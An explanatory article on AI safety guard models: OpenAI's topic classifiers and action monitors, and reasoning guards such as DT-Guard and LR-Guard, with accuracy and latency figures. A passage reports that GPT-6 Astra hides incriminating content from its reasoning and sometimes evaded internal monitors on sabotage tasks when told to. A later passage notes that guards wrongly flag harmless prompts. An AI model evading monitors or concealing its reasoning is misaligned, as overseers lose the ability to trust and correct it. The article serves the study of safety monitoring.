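OpenAI has used reasoning in its safeguards since at least April 2025, when it announced a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" for its o3 and o4-mini models. The monitor looks for prompts about biological and chemical threats, according to *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (Gülen, 2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, describes a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. Only biology-related content goes on to more compute-intensive classification. OpenAI's internal reasoning guard also runs after small classifiers.

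A topic filter only has to detect what a request is about, so it can escalate both a biology student's homework and a request for help with a pathogen without judging anyone's intentions. It should therefore miss few harmful requests that state their topic openly. But the slow guard then has to process a lot of homework, and a request that hides its topic could still get past the filter. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead, which should send fewer harmless biology requests to the second stage, but these signs are harder for a fast classifier to detect than a topic.

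OpenAI now also uses classifiers that read activations for signs of cyber abuse, which it added with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the model after GPT-5.6, lists the model's own refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as the layers of defence.

Another monitor at OpenAI checks for harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that this monitor covers all external uses of Astra that involve software tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI selects these uses by the type of activity rather than by how suspicious they look. It makes sense to use more compute to monitor a model that runs programs, because it can do more damage than one that only writes text. The overview gives no figures for the monitor's compute use, recall or false alarms.

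Internally, OpenAI monitors complete records of Astra's work, including its written reasoning. That reasoning may be getting less reliable as evidence, because OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. A guard that writes its own rationale about a user's request doesn't depend on the target model's reasoning being honest.

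A 9 September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures in alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to a monitor that has raised no alarms.

### Guards that reason without writing

An operator might not need a second stage if a guard could keep the benefits of reasoning at the speed of a classifier. One approach, taken by Ant Group's 4-billion-parameter DT-Guard, is to use rationales only in training. After training, it outputs three short labels in order: the intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of harm and the verdict. The first two labels are in a sense a very short rationale, since DT-Guard writes them before the verdict.

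Liu and colleagues tested the intent label without rationales. The label raised average F1 from 0.851 to 0.856, a small difference given that the comparison had no repeated runs.

DT-Guard's later training concentrates on its mistakes. The researchers ran the guard three times on each training example. If it was wrong every time, they trained it further on the correct answer with a rationale. If it was right only once or twice, they used its own correct and incorrect outputs for preference training. GuardReasoner's developers, by contrast, had dropped the examples that their guard always got wrong. Training DT-Guard on the examples it always got wrong raised F1 only from 0.860 to 0.864, and the preference training then raised it to 0.878.

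That final score is higher than Qwen3Guard-8B's 0.858 and YuFeng-XGuard-8B's 0.845. But on the prompts in the WildGuard test set, which are a mix of direct and adversarial, DT-Guard scored 0.888 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.891. One reason may be that only 1.35% of DT-Guard's 811,897 training examples have the "attack" label. Liu and colleagues don't report latency, although writing three labels should take far less time than writing a full rationale.

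Another approach is to keep the reasoning in the guard's hidden states. CoLaGuard, which does this, took 342 milliseconds per query, about the same as the 331-millisecond average for the hypothetical pair of Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner. It also avoids the waits of more than four seconds that a small group of users would have with the pair.

LR-Guard, from October 2026, goes further by processing its 32 learned tokens all at once. Eight of them stand for the argument that the prompt is safe, eight for the argument that it is unsafe, and 16 for weighing the two. Islam and colleagues measured its speed against the guard that served as its teacher, which writes these arguments out. Both ran on one H100 processor:

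| Output | LR-Guard | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70 ms | 9,360 ms |
| Verdict and quoted phrases | 505 ms | 9,821 ms |
| Verdict, phrases and reconstructed reasoning | 2,800 ms | – |
| Verdict and phrases, 50 inputs at a time | 61 ms per input | 664 ms per input |

LR-Guard does its hidden reasoning very quickly and spends most of its 505 milliseconds writing out the unsafe phrases and the final label. The last row shows the total time for a batch divided by 50, so a user in that batch would wait about three seconds. Other guards that reason in hidden states are 9 to 13 times as fast as their counterparts that write out their reasoning, according to figures that Islam and colleagues collected from three papers.

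LR-Guard's accuracy is harder to credit to reasoning. Its F1, averaged over nine combinations of training and test data, is 0.2 points higher than its teacher's and about 1.5 points higher than that of the label-only guard from the researchers' earlier study. The reweighted loss might explain the lead over the label-only guard, both for LR-Guard and for its teacher. On the WildGuard test set, LR-Guard trained on WildGuard's data scored 88.87, while WildGuard itself, a single-pass guard from 2024, scored 88.9.

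The hidden tokens seem to affect the verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' activations with those from another prompt. LR-Guard's confidence in the correct answer generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label. This is more direct evidence of influence than Na's measurements of written rationales. But the tokens could simply store an early verdict, so the result doesn't show that they carry out three separate lines of argument.

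LR-Guard can reconstruct its reasoning in words, but the result isn't always faithful. In a check of 100 examples by one annotator, all three parts kept the teacher's meaning in 72. In 15, the reconstructed argument supported the opposite of LR-Guard's own verdict, which could mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

Unfamiliar data also remains a problem. The version trained on WildGuard's data wrongly flagged about 6% of safe prompts in WildGuard's test set and 40% in Aegis 2.0, another public dataset. If an operator with traffic like Aegis used this version to block requests, it would refuse two in five harmless requests. Using it as a first stage would harm users less, but if the second stage used 50 times as much compute, escalating 40% of traffic would raise average compute to 21 units instead of 3.5.
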